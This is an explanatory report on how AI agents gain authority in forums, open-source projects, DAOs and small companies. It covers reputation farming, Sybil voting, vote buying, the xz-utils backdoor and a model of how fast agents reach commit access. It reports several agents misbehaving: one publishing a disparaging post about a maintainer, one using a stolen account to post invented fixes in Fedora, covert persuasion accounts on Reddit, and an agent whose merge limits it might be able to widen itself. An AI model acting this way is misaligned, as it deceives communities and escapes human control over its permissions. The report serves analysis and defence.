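# How AI agents gain positions of authority in small human institutions

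## What authority in a small institution is, and how an AI agent can hold it

Forums, volunteer software projects, clubs and small companies run on their own rules, which give some members power over others. A forum moderator can delete a post and ban its author. The head of a software project can refuse a change that a stranger spent a month on. A position of authority, or office, is a role whose holder makes decisions that bind other members. These institutions are small because they have no state power behind them, though some have millions of users and some hold a lot of money. People have usually held the offices, with help from simple programs. AI agents can now do much of the work that earns a person such an office, and in some groups they can also vote or pay out funds.

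### AI agents and their operators

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that takes actions over many steps without a human approving each one. A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers make it an agent by adding a goal and tools such as memory, a computer interface and a web browser. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent plans, adapts as it goes and works "with little to no human oversight".

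The line between a chatbot and an agent is less settled. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents. Its working test for inclusion required autonomy, the ability to pursue a high-level goal, direct action on the outside world, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, a system had to make at least three tool calls in a row on its own, choose its tools, and have write access to a computer. A program that passes this test can maintain a forum account, submit code to a project or send a payment.

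Every agent has an operator, the person or company that sets it up, pays for it and gives it instructions. Other members see an account with a name and a history, but not the operator, who can rewrite the agent's instructions overnight, run ten copies of it, or switch it off.

### Four kinds of institution and their offices

The positions of authority in an online community are moderator and administrator, whose holders can remove content, block accounts or grant such powers to others. The English Wikipedia, for example, has some 800 administrators, who can delete pages, lock them against editing and block other editors. *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (Gilbert, 2026) is by a researcher who also moderates AskHistorians, a history forum on Reddit. Moderators there and elsewhere are volunteers who curate content and protect members, and since the launch of ChatGPT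 they have also had to keep out machine-written posts. Gilbert cites estimates that as much as 40% of the content on LinkedIn is AI-generated, against around 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference.

A volunteer software project publishes its code and lets anyone propose a change, usually as a pull request, a packaged edit that the project can merge or reject. A maintainer decides what enters the project. Commit access is the technical right to change the code directly, and maintainers don't always have it. In some projects only maintainers have commit access, while others also count people who write documentation but no code as maintainers, according to Open Source Guides' *Understanding governance for your growing project*. Being able to refuse a change matters as much as being able to merge one. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer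 of the Python tool Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's submission because the project was not accepting submissions from AI. The agent then allegedly published a disparaging blog post about him, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026).

Larger projects split these powers. The Apache Software Foundation is a US charity that hosts many open-source projects. Its *How it works* says that a committer can write to the code, but a project management committee can accept or reject the committer's changes, and only the committee can approve a release. For ordinary decisions, a few votes in favour and none against are enough. A committee member who votes against has to explain why or offer an alternative.

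A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that controls its money and rules through votes recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party runs. Members hold tokens, units on that ledger that people can buy, sell and give away. In most DAOs one token carries one vote, so an account's voting power is the number of tokens it holds or votes on behalf of others. Someone submits a proposal, such as a payment from the common fund or a change in fees, and token holders vote for or against it. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) explains that some DAOs vote directly on the blockchain, where programs apply the rules, and others vote on an outside website, which is cheaper but makes it possible to ignore the result.

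Many DAOs set a quorum, the minimum amount of voting power that must take part for a vote to count. Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and a quorum of 40,000. If holders of 50,000 tokens vote, 25,001 tokens are enough to decide the matter for everybody. Such a DAO may have no chair or treasurer, but whoever has enough voting power holds similar authority, because they can spend the fund and rewrite the rules.

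In a small company, the most familiar case, shareholders elect directors, the directors choose officers, and the officers hire staff, sign contracts and spend money. Non-profit corporations can follow the same pattern. For example, the members of the Apache Software Foundation, whose legal position resembles that of shareholders, elect nine directors every year, and the directors elect the officers.

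Small institutions are practical places to study AI agents because the stakes are relatively low and the records are often public. A mistake usually loses a group some time, trust or money, far less than a mistake in a government or an army could. Some losses are still large, and in April 2022 an anonymous attacker took $182 million from one DAO, Beanstalk. Wikipedia's software logs every block, code-hosting sites show who proposed which change, and blockchains preserve votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that relied on such public records. Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight major DAOs and compared the results with the human voters' decisions. The public record is incomplete, however. Apache projects discuss most things in public but vote on new committers on private mailing lists, and a blockchain shows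 which account voted but not who or what controls it.

### Five routes to an office

The oldest route to authority in volunteer projects is a record of contributions. Apache began with a group of programmers who exchanged fixes for a web server and gave direct access to the code to those they thought had earned it. *How To Become A Committer*, a guide for one of the Apache Software Foundation's projects, sets a modest requirement of three or four decent patches, followed by a nomination from an existing committer. Answering other people's questions respectfully often counts for more than brilliant code. An agent can supply both patches and polite answers in quantity, which makes it easy to farm reputation by contributing mainly to build a record that will later earn trust.

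Some communities elect their administrators. On the English Wikipedia, a candidate normally needs a long editing history and then faces a public vote. A candidate with more than 75% support passes, and one with less than 65% fails. In between, a small group of senior users called bureaucrats weighs the discussion and decides. This kind of election relies on each account belonging to a separate person. In a Sybil attack, one party votes with many accounts that appear to be independent people. Agents make this easier because each account can now have its own plausible history and writing style.

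The effect of a Sybil attack depends on the voting rule. If each token carries one vote, splitting a hundred tokens among a hundred accounts adds no votes, but it hides that one party holds them all. Under quadratic voting, which is meant to curb the influence of the wealthy, an account's votes grow only with the square root of the tokens it puts in. A hundred tokens therefore give ten votes in one account but a hundred votes when split among a hundred accounts. Xia and colleagues say this weakness becomes acute when agents can create accounts cheaply.

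An agent can also gain votes through delegation. A delegate is an account that votes with tokens that others still own. Delegation appeals to holders because reading every proposal in a busy DAO is a lot of work. Balietti and colleagues cite an average participation rate of about 6.3% in DAOs, against 70 to 80% in traditional corporations, and suggest that agents could follow the proposals and vote according to preferences that each holder sets in advance. The Arbitrum DAO, which governs a blockchain network, has already had an AI voting pool. Xia and colleagues worry that a single capable agent could concentrate voting power by gathering delegations from a great many holders, and that the outcome might then reflect the preferences of whoever runs the model.

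Buying authority requires no track record or supporters. In mid-2024 a large holder known as Humpy gathered tokens of Compound, a lending service governed by a DAO, across several wallets. Humpy then used them to pass a proposal that sent part of Compound's reserves to a vault Humpy controlled. Many in the community called it an attack, although it went through the DAO's own voting procedure. The buyer doesn't have to be human, because a blockchain checks whether a transaction has a valid signature, and an agent with a key and some money can produce one.

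The last route is appointment from above, which is probably the most common one online. University of Colorado Boulder's *Implicit Feudalism* (2021), an essay on how internet groups govern themselves, compares them unfavourably with a neighbourhood garden club that has eight pages of bylaws and an elected president. In most online groups, which have nothing comparable, administrators are nearly all-powerful, and ordinary members can hold them to account only by appealing to the company that owns the platform. One person can make an agent a moderator by changing a setting. One person can also appoint an agent in a software project whose founder has the final say, usually called a "benevolent dictator for life", or in a small company with a single owner.

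These routes are often combined. An Apache committer needs a track record, a nomination and a vote. An operator could buy tokens and delegate them to an agent, whose power would then come from a purchase it played no part in.

### Tools, appointed agents and agents that win a place

News reports tend to use the same words for three different situations. The first is a tool with a narrow power, such as a spam filter. Reddit's Rules Hub is a more capable example. Its older counterpart, Automod, looks for particular words or patterns, whereas the Rules Hub uses a language model to judge whether a post violates the intent of a community's rule. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, reports that it had been tested in more than 700 communities by August 2026. It can remove posts automatically, which is a real power over other people. But it holds no office,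 because the human moderators write the rules, choose whether it removes posts or only flags them, and can leave it off.

An agent has been given an office when the rules or the people in charge assign it decisions that would otherwise belong to a member or an officer. Ailve DAO, a prototype that Balietti and colleagues describe, puts an AI agent in charge of all proposals. The agent analyses them, votes on them, and can determine the result and pay out the money. Its designers wrote this role into the system, so the agent did not have to win anyone's confidence first.

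An agent that gains an office by its own conduct has to persuade a group that could have refused. The closest example is "Kai Gritun", an agent that opened an account on the code-hosting site GitHub on 1 February 2026. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that it opened 103 pull requests across 95 code repositories within two weeks. Several projects merged its work, and the agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid services, citing the merged code as proof of competence. The merged code gave the agent standing rather than an office. A merged pull request adds to an account's record but gives it no power over anyone, although some projects grant commit access on the basis of such a record.

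"Conduct" here means what the account did, with no implication of ambition. Staufer and colleagues similarly use words such as "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes.

### Three questions to ask of every case

Members of an institution may not know that an agent is an AI, since most of the agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues do not disclose this by default to users or third parties. Some operators choose to disclose it. In *First Commits* (2026), a blog post hosted by the developers of the Linux file system bcachefs, an AI announces its first three commits under its own name, roughly 900 lines in total. According to the post, the project's maintainer reviewed them in the usual way. Members who mistake an agent for a person are trusting someone who does not exist, while those who know it is an AI can apply a rule about AI, set a higher bar or refuse outright.

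The operator or the members may have wanted an agent to have power, or neither may have, if the agent came upon a role as a means to some other task. These cases can look identical from outside. A record like Kai Gritun's, for example, would read the same whether or not the operator had ordered it. An exchange on AIR-L, a mailing list for internet researchers, shows how quickly people look for the person behind an agent. On 15 October 2026 the list received Velvet Vale's *Introduction* (2026), a message from an account that presented itself as an AI, admitted to human oversight, and asked whether it might take part. Ten minutes later a member, Julian Hopkins, replied that the agent was not an independent entity and that the person who had created it should introduce it. But responsibility does not always lead back to one person. In a DAO, as Xia and colleagues note, the chain from the model's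 developer to the operator to the organisation is unclear, and no current framework assigns liability along it.

How easily power can be taken back depends largely on how it was gained. Token holders who delegate their tokens still own them and can choose another delegate. A project can withdraw commit access in a minute, but code that the agent has already merged stays in place until someone finds it and removes it. The Apache Software Foundation's board can dissolve a project's committee by resolution at any time, but members of an ordinary forum have no similar power over an administrator they dislike. Bought votes are the hardest to undo. In February 2022 one user acquired enough tokens to take over a small DAO called Build Finance and, on the second attempt, passed a proposal granting control over the issue of new tokens. The other members lost all say in the organisation. They asked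 for the money back, about $470,000, and did not get it.

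## How a record of contributions turns into access: volunteer software projects

Volunteer software projects give contributors authority in small steps that are often unwritten. A newcomer sends a patch, a small change to the code, and the maintainers merge it. After merging a few more, they recognize the contributor's name and begin asking for the contributor's opinion of other people's patches. Eventually they give the account commit access. Agents have already taken the early steps in public projects, some at a pace that no volunteer with a job could sustain.

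### From the first patch to commit access

A contributor's first patch is usually minor. Many projects label easy problems as "good first issues" to give newcomers somewhere to start, and some now protect these issues as learning opportunities, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026). Agents also take these issues. Willison (2026) noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent that later published an attack on a Matplotlib maintainer had responded to one.

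A contributor can keep submitting patches without commit access. At LLVM, a large compiler project, someone else can merge them, as developers there explain in *Encouraging Reviewers to Merge on Behalf of PR Authors without commit access*. As a contributor's patches are merged, maintainers become familiar with that person, which changes how they treat the next patch. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) compared core and occasional contributors who use coding agents, and concluded that a contributor's reputation affects whether maintainers merge agent-written code, much as it does for human-written code. An operator who runs an agent through an established account therefore benefits from that account's reputation.

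Contributors next begin reviewing other people's patches, usually informally. Commit access then often confirms a role that the person already plays. The number of patches someone has contributed is only part of what earns access. OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that Peter Steinberger started in November 2025, and many unsupervised agents now run on it. Its maintainers describe how they became involved in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. One got Steinberger's attention with security work, another came with the idea of a Microsoft Teams plugin, and a third noticed how many questions people were asking in voice chat and looked for ways to help.

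### The xz-utils backdoor

The best-known abuse of this path began before AI agents were capable of it. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan started helping with xz-utils, a compression library that many Linux systems depend on. Its one maintainer, Lasse Collin, was unpaid. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the later events from the project's mailing list and code history.

Jia Tan sent a first patch on 29 October 2021, a harmless settings file for text editors. More harmless patches followed, and by late April 2022 Collin had merged four. Then other accounts began to complain. In early June "Jigar Kumar" wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, that the project was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might get a bigger role. "Jigar Kumar" then complained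 that patches were sitting unused on the mailing list, and "Dennis Ens" sympathized with Collin about his health and suggested he hand over part of the work. By the end of June Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already". Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and the accounts were probably sockpuppets, extra accounts that someone used to pressure Collin while hiding their identity.

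The handover was gradual. Jia Tan was summarising release plans in September 2022, joined the project's organisation on GitHub in October, and shared the address for bug reports from November. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, which is the earliest firm evidence of commit access. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) also dates the promotion from the first change that Jia Tan merged alone. Commit access therefore came 14 months after the first patch. The usual figure of two years or more covers the whole operation, because Jia Tan did not plant the backdoor until February 2024, almost 28 months after that patch.

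Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, examined 1,020 code changes, 2,944 GitHub events and 307 mailing list messages, and found that Jia Tan mostly wrote code in 2022 and mostly did maintenance in 2023, such as handling translations, the build system and the automated tests. Few volunteers want these chores, which lead to control over the systems that support the code. In March 2023, for example, Jia Tan changed the settings of a Google bug-hunting service so that its reports went to Jia Tan. In January 2024, Jia Tan moved the project's website to a place Jia Tan controlled.

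The backdoor relied on this kind of control. Jia Tan hid the harmful code in binary test files, which reviewers rarely examine closely, and put the script that activated it only in the release package, where people reading the public code would not see it. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through the remote login service. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using too much processor time and reported the problem on 28 March 2024, early enough to prevent widespread use of the backdoor.

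Przymus and Durieux expect that growing automation in software engineering could make such complex and laborious attacks simpler. This attack mostly required patience, since somebody had to write decent patches, answer mail and do chores for more than two years to target one project.

### How long access takes: a simple model

Suppose a project grants commit access after T accepted contributions. If an account submits r contributions a day and maintainers accept each one with probability p, the account averages rp acceptances a day, so the expected time to access is T/(rp) days.

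If a project grants access after 20 accepted patches (T = 20), a volunteer who sends a patch every ten days (r = 0.1) and has 80% of them accepted (p = 0.8) needs 20/(0.1 × 0.8) = 250 days. An agent that sends two a day and has 40% accepted needs 20/(2 × 0.4) = 25 days, a tenth of the time. Where three or four patches are enough, as in the Apache committer guide, the same agent needs about five days.

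These values are illustrative, and p in particular varies a lot. Greptile's *prs on openclaw*, a blog post by a company that sells AI code review, reports that OpenClaw merged 9% of pull requests for new features and 35% of those for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. The table applies both rates to an agent that submits two pull requests a day.

| Contributor | r per day | p | Days if T = 4 | Days if T = 20 |
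|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 0.1 | 0.80 | 50 | 250 |
| Agent, assumed rate | 2 | 0.40 | 5 | 25 |
| Agent, refactoring at OpenClaw's rate | 2 | 0.35 | 6 | 29 |
| Agent, new features at OpenClaw's rate | 2 | 0.09 | 22 | 111 |

Agents' acceptance rates appear far higher across GitHub as a whole. LogicStar, which tracks pull requests on the site, finds that project owners merged 93% of closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 77% of those from GitHub Copilot, compared with 80% of those from humans. But many of the agents' pull requests probably come from people running agents in their own projects, where acceptance is nearly a formality, so pull requests from a stranger's agent are likely to be accepted less often.

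An operator can also choose a project where p is high. In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, dparkmit describes using agents to send pull requests for about a week and having none merged. dparkmit then asked Claude to survey eighteen major projects for the one most likely to merge an unknown contributor's work, picked Dify, a platform for building AI applications, and had 19 pull requests merged in 25 days. At that rate, reaching T = 20 takes less than four weeks.

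Running many accounts changes the odds more than running one account faster. Suppose a project that has received its T contributions still grants access only 5% of the time. An operator with one account in each of 50 such projects has a 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, chance of getting into at least one, provided that the projects decide independently and nobody connects the accounts. This suits an attacker who needs access to a project but does not much mind which one. It helps less against a particular target, because a project counts each account's contributions separately. The extra accounts can still praise one another's work or pressure a tired maintainer, as the accounts around Jia Tan did.

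The model leaves out two things that slow agents down. Maintainers have limited time, so p falls as r rises, and a project that receives forty pull requests a week from one stranger may simply block the account. Many maintainers also want to have known someone for a while before giving them access. If a project insists on a minimum period M, the time to access becomes the larger of M and T/(rp), so an agent that reaches T early still has to wait until M has passed. Jia Tan had a wait of this kind, with eight months between the fourth merged patch and the first direct change. A minimum period does little against parallel accounts, because an operator can wait in hundreds of projects at once for the price of running the agents, whereas a person can do so in only one or two.

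### Why a good record is weak evidence

Economists and computer scientists worked out most of the theory behind this problem two decades ago, for online markets and file-sharing networks. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, 2001) analyzes a repeated game in which strangers meet in pairs, each can cooperate or cheat, and anyone can freely swap a bad name for a new one. Punishing known cheats then achieves little, because they come back as newcomers. Cooperation survives if everyone treats newcomers badly for a while, including the honest ones, so that taking a new name always brings a penalty. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues", and they proved that no other arrangement does substantially better while people can change names freely.

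In a software project, the early patches serve as dues. They keep out a cheat only if the effort or expense of producing them exceeds what the cheat expects to gain. In the model above, the volunteer has to write 25 patches to get 20 accepted, which at eight hours each is 200 hours of skilled work. The agent has to produce 50, which comes to $250 if each one costs $5 in computing. A project can respond by asking for more patches, but each additional patch burdens human newcomers much more than agents. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* describes how newcomers' patches have also become less valuable to maintainers. A maintainer who understands a problem and can direct a coding agent may now need less effort to produce a fix than to evaluate somebody else's, so the newcomer's patch no longer helps much.

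John Douceur named the Sybil attack in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a system can only test whether each account has some scarce resource, such as computing power. A party with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can then pass as ten members. If the system tests accounts at different times, the party can reuse the same resources to pass as any number of members. Software projects are close to this worst case because they assess newcomers whenever they arrive. The scarce resource in these projects used to be a competent person's spare time.

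If members rate or endorse one another and a reputation score is calculated from the whole network, an attacker can exploit it with fake accounts whenever the score depends only on the pattern of endorsements and not on who the members are. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved this for every such function, called symmetric, in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005). An attacker can create enough fake accounts to copy the entire network, with the same endorsements between the copies as between the originals. The attacker then controls a copy of the most respected member, which gets the same score as the original because its place in the pattern is identical.

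An asymmetric reputation function starts from particular members whom the evaluator already trusts and counts only trust that flows outward from them. Fake accounts then gain little by endorsing each other, because little trust reaches them. Projects whose founder personally knows the committers work roughly like this. But this approach depends entirely on the people at the starting point, and in xz-utils that was one exhausted maintainer. The fake accounts there could write to him directly instead of inflating a score.

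A genuine record can also cover the wrong kind of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes a hypothetical security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with 92% success, checked by automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks, and also 30 security audits with 85% success, checked by experts. A single score would favour the first agent, although the second has the relevant experience. The paper proposes a separate record for each type of work, weighted by how strictly the work was verified. It reports no experiment, and the design addresses only competence. Jia Tan was competent at the work the job required, so a separate record for maintenance would have looked excellent.

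Agents further weaken the link between a contributor and their record. According to *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026), a known contributor's name is now weaker evidence of how a change was made, since an agent may have written most of it. Reputation is still useful, but it cannot fully replace evidence about the specific change.

### How far agents have got

Kai Gritun, the agent account that offered maintainers paid services, opened its 103 pull requests at about seven a day. They went to 95 repositories, at least 87 of which received only one. Contributing this way builds a portfolio for selling services but no familiarity with any single project. No project that merged its code is known to have given it the right to review or merge other people's code.

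The developer of another agent reported 49 merged pull requests in 41 days, or about 1.2 a day. At that pace, the agent would reach T = 20 in 17 days if all its merged pull requests were in a single project. This agent, too, is not known to have gained anything beyond merged code. One of the projects that accepted its work was Starship, a tool for customising the command line. Starship's policy, quoted in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), strictly prohibits contributions from unsupervised agents running in a loop. In a project that enforces such a rule, p is zero for an unsupervised agent that identifies itself as one.

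The clearest example of reputation farming comes from OpenClaw, where maintainers used to see a badge showing how many of an account's pull requests had been merged. People copied other contributors' pull requests and submitted them as their own. Vincent Koc, one of the maintainers, told GitHub that they were trying "to build credibility", because more merges were a sign of trust. Fake accounts can't forge a merge count, since maintainers decide what to merge, but copied work can still raise it. Koc described the copying as done by people, who may or may not have used agents. Other contributors certainly automated their work. Josh Lehman, another maintainer, described accounts with several hundred pull requests each, produced by systems that searched the project for issues to fix. There is no report that anyone became a maintainer through copied work. The team now gives more weight to transcripts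 of contributors' conversations with their agents, and to screenshots that prove someone tested the change.

An agent can also gain access without building its own record of contributions, by using the account of someone who already has one. In May 2026 a member of the quality assurance team at Fedora, a Linux distribution, found that a contributor's account had been reassigning and closing bugs and posting invented fixes. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that the contributor denied any involvement and said someone had stolen his credentials. According to the summary of an LWN article titled *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, the agent had also persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Fedora's installer, and several other projects had accepted its pull requests. Fedora revoked the account's group privileges. If the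 contributor's explanation is right, the agent had been using privileges that a human had earned.

### Agents with permission to merge

No known public record describes a project giving commit access or a maintainer's role to an AI agent that arrived as a stranger. The nearest case is an agent called Bob, which received limited merge rights from its creator, Erik. Bob runs eight to twelve sessions a day and blogs about them. Its post *One Week, 50 PRs* (2026) lists 50 pull requests to ActivityWatch, an open-source time tracker, of which maintainers had merged 36 by the end of the week. At that rate, about five a day, an agent would reach T = 20 in four days. But Erik maintains ActivityWatch, so the figure is weak evidence of how maintainers who didn't know Bob would have treated the same work.

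Bob asked for merge rights on 6 March 2026 because half of its sessions were ending with every task stuck in Erik's review queue. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026) describes a request limited to documentation, tests and fixes to the automated checks in Bob's own workspace repository. Erik replied, "Continue." A script now checks that Bob wrote each pull request, that all automated tests pass, that an AI reviewer has finished with it, and that it doesn't touch protected files such as Bob's own operating instructions. The system logs every merge so that Erik can look through them later. Bob reports that the share of blocked sessions fell from 50% to 20%, measured over ten sessions.

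The limits changed within a week. In the revised list in *Autonomous PR Management* (Bob, 2026), changes to the automated checks and blog posts need human approval again, while changes to internal scripts no longer do. The first pull request to pass through the whole system, on 16 March, changed one of those scripts. The program that decides what Bob may merge is in the same folder, and neither post makes clear whether Bob could merge a change to that program without Erik. This matters little in a private workspace with one human, where Bob's merges affect nobody else. In a shared project, the same gap would let someone with limited merge rights expand them, but Bob's changes to shared projects still need human approval.

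The AI that contributes to bcachefs has more of the familiarity with a project that normally leads to commit access. In a post, it says it had been reading the file system's code, debugging test failures and helping users in chat before it put its name to any commits. During the review, the maintainer, Kent Overstreet, caught an unnecessary step in its design, and the AI caught a fault that could have overwritten good test results with empty ones. Overstreet put his name to the commits as reviewer. The post does not mention the AI having any right to merge code.

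### Code that nobody reviews

Where nobody reviews an agent's pull requests, the agent has much of the power of commit access without the title.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) covers 230 merged agent pull requests from 7 May to 5 June 2026, in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer. In a later Amplifying snapshot of 268, the share was 54.5%. In the first sample, people reviewed 87.5% of the merged pull requests from Cursor but only a third of those from Claude Code, and half of those from OpenAI's Codex were merged within 11 minutes.

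The samples are small. The measure counts only reviewers who are neither the author nor a bot, so it misses developers who read an agent's code on screen and merge it without a formal review. Much of the unreviewed code probably comes from people using their own agents in their own projects. These results therefore don't show that half of all strangers' agents get their code merged unread.

The amount of agent-assisted code in important projects is nevertheless growing. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, searched 5,682 repositories behind the most widely used software packages for commits that declare AI involvement. The share of such commits rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. These figures exclude undeclared use. Some OpenClaw maintainers also now use AI tools to check AI-written submissions. A maintainer who relies on such a tool may approve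 a patch that no human has read closely, and that patch counts towards the submitting account's record like any other.

### If the code is good, does it matter who wrote it?

Many maintainers would answer that useful code is useful whoever wrote it. Steinberger says "Nobody cares if you wrote the code or not", though he does care whether the contributor has thought about the feature. The quality of agents' work also supports this view more than it did a year ago. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal software involve AI, and says that the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, now almost never receive pull requests that don't work. The usual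 problem is that working pull requests don't fit the project's plans.

Some of the benefits are clear. ActivityWatch had a years-old bug on Windows that no human had got round to fixing. It made the program treat its user as having been away for 49 days. The cause was a clock that counted milliseconds in a 32-bit number and therefore returned to zero after 49.7 days. Bob fixed it by changing one line.

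This is a good argument for merging a patch but a much weaker one for granting commit access, which lets a contributor make later changes that other people may never check. Jia Tan's early patches were fine, and Collin was right to accept them on their merits. In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that the restrictions many projects introduced in 2026 reduce poor submissions from outsiders, but that the malicious releases in both xz-utils and Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack on software packages, came from accounts that projects already trusted.

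Accepting good patches from agents may also harm a project in a way that can't be seen in any single patch. *You can contribute if you* (2026) raises the concern that AI lets contributors bypass the learning, trust-building and sense of giving back through which people become maintainers. If agents take the easy issues, fewer people will get their start by fixing them, and in a few years the only contributor with a long record and time to spare may be an agent.

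## How people respond to AI agents in their groups

A maintainer who grants commit access and a member who votes for an administrator are both trusting an account with power over other people. The evidence on whether people would trust an AI agent with such power is mostly indirect. Researchers have tested whether people notice an agent in their team, share money fairly with it, pick it as a partner, or change their minds when it argues with them. These results don't show whether people would give an agent authority, because someone who likes working with an agent and finds it convincing may still refuse to let it ban anyone.

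People did not elect or appoint an AI in any of the experiments described here. Two election studies come closest. In *To Mask or to Mirror* (2025), groups of four elect a leader for a task, but the candidates are people, and the AI models only simulate human participants. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), both the candidates and the voters are simulated agents.

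### Agents that pass as people

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied 905 people in 572 teams of three. Some teams were all human, and others had one or two AI members. Each team chatted by text for ten minutes about one of three tasks: ranking items for surviving a crash landing in the cold, settling a dilemma about a self-driving car, or inventing a film plot. The researchers instructed some agents to be supportive, encouraging others and looking for agreement, and some to be contrarian, questioning whatever the team was settling on. They did not tell participants that AI might be involved, and they instructed the agents never to reveal it.

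Afterwards, participants identified 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI. They also mistook 27.6% of their human teammates for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The agents' manner affected teams even though people rarely recognized them as AI. In teams with two people, a contrarian agent lowered psychological safety (the feeling that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished) by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human teams, and lowered independent raters' scores for the discussion by 0.86. A supportive agent raised those scores by 0.59 but had no reliable effect on safety. Yet people who worked with a contrarian agent on the survival task improved their own rankings more than people in all-human teams. Members who judge a colleague by how the conversation felt could therefore misjudge how much the colleague helped.

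Ten minutes among strangers is a weak test of whether an agent could deceive a community for months. People may also be better at spotting an AI once they have a reason to look for one. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted with a person and an AI without being told that either was an AI, and trusted the AI more. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. But the sample is small, and choosing between two partners is easier than judging a single account with nothing to compare it to.

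A longer deception took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran 13 AI accounts there without members' consent. The accounts used invented identities and posted more than 1,000 comments. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, the researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Reddit's chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft paper went offline.

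Because the paper is no longer available, the experiment is poor evidence of how well the accounts persuaded people. It is better evidence that agents can take part in a busy forum for months, since members argued with the accounts without being told they were AI. The accounts built up a history there, but they were commenters with no authority over other members.

### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

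A candidate for office usually has to make a case to the members. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

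In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a custom-built chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

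| Study | Persuader | Contact | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Ordinary people | One conversation | 4.7 points out of 100 |
| | Professional canvassers | One conversation | 6.9 points |
| | Elite debaters | One conversation | 8.3 points |
| | AI | One conversation | About 13 points |
| Velez and colleagues | Openly persuasive AI | One conversation | 0.36 standard deviations |
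| | Covertly persuasive AI | Eight weeks | 0.034 standard deviations |

The two studies use different scales, so their rows are not directly comparable. When opinion is measured as a yes-or-no vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the open conversation moved it by 21 percentage points and the eight covert weeks moved it by 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero on that measure.

Much of the difference seems to come from how much argument people encountered. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only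 about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten of the people assigned to it never encountered the subject. Those who did see its arguments still changed their views much less than people in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention persuades less than a sustained discussion.

The studies also differed in what participants knew. Hackenburg and colleagues hid whether the partner was an AI, while participants in the study by Velez and colleagues knew they were using a chatbot but not what it was trying to do. The eight-week result therefore does not show that AI accounts posing as people persuade poorly. Participants could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, but it persuaded them anyway.

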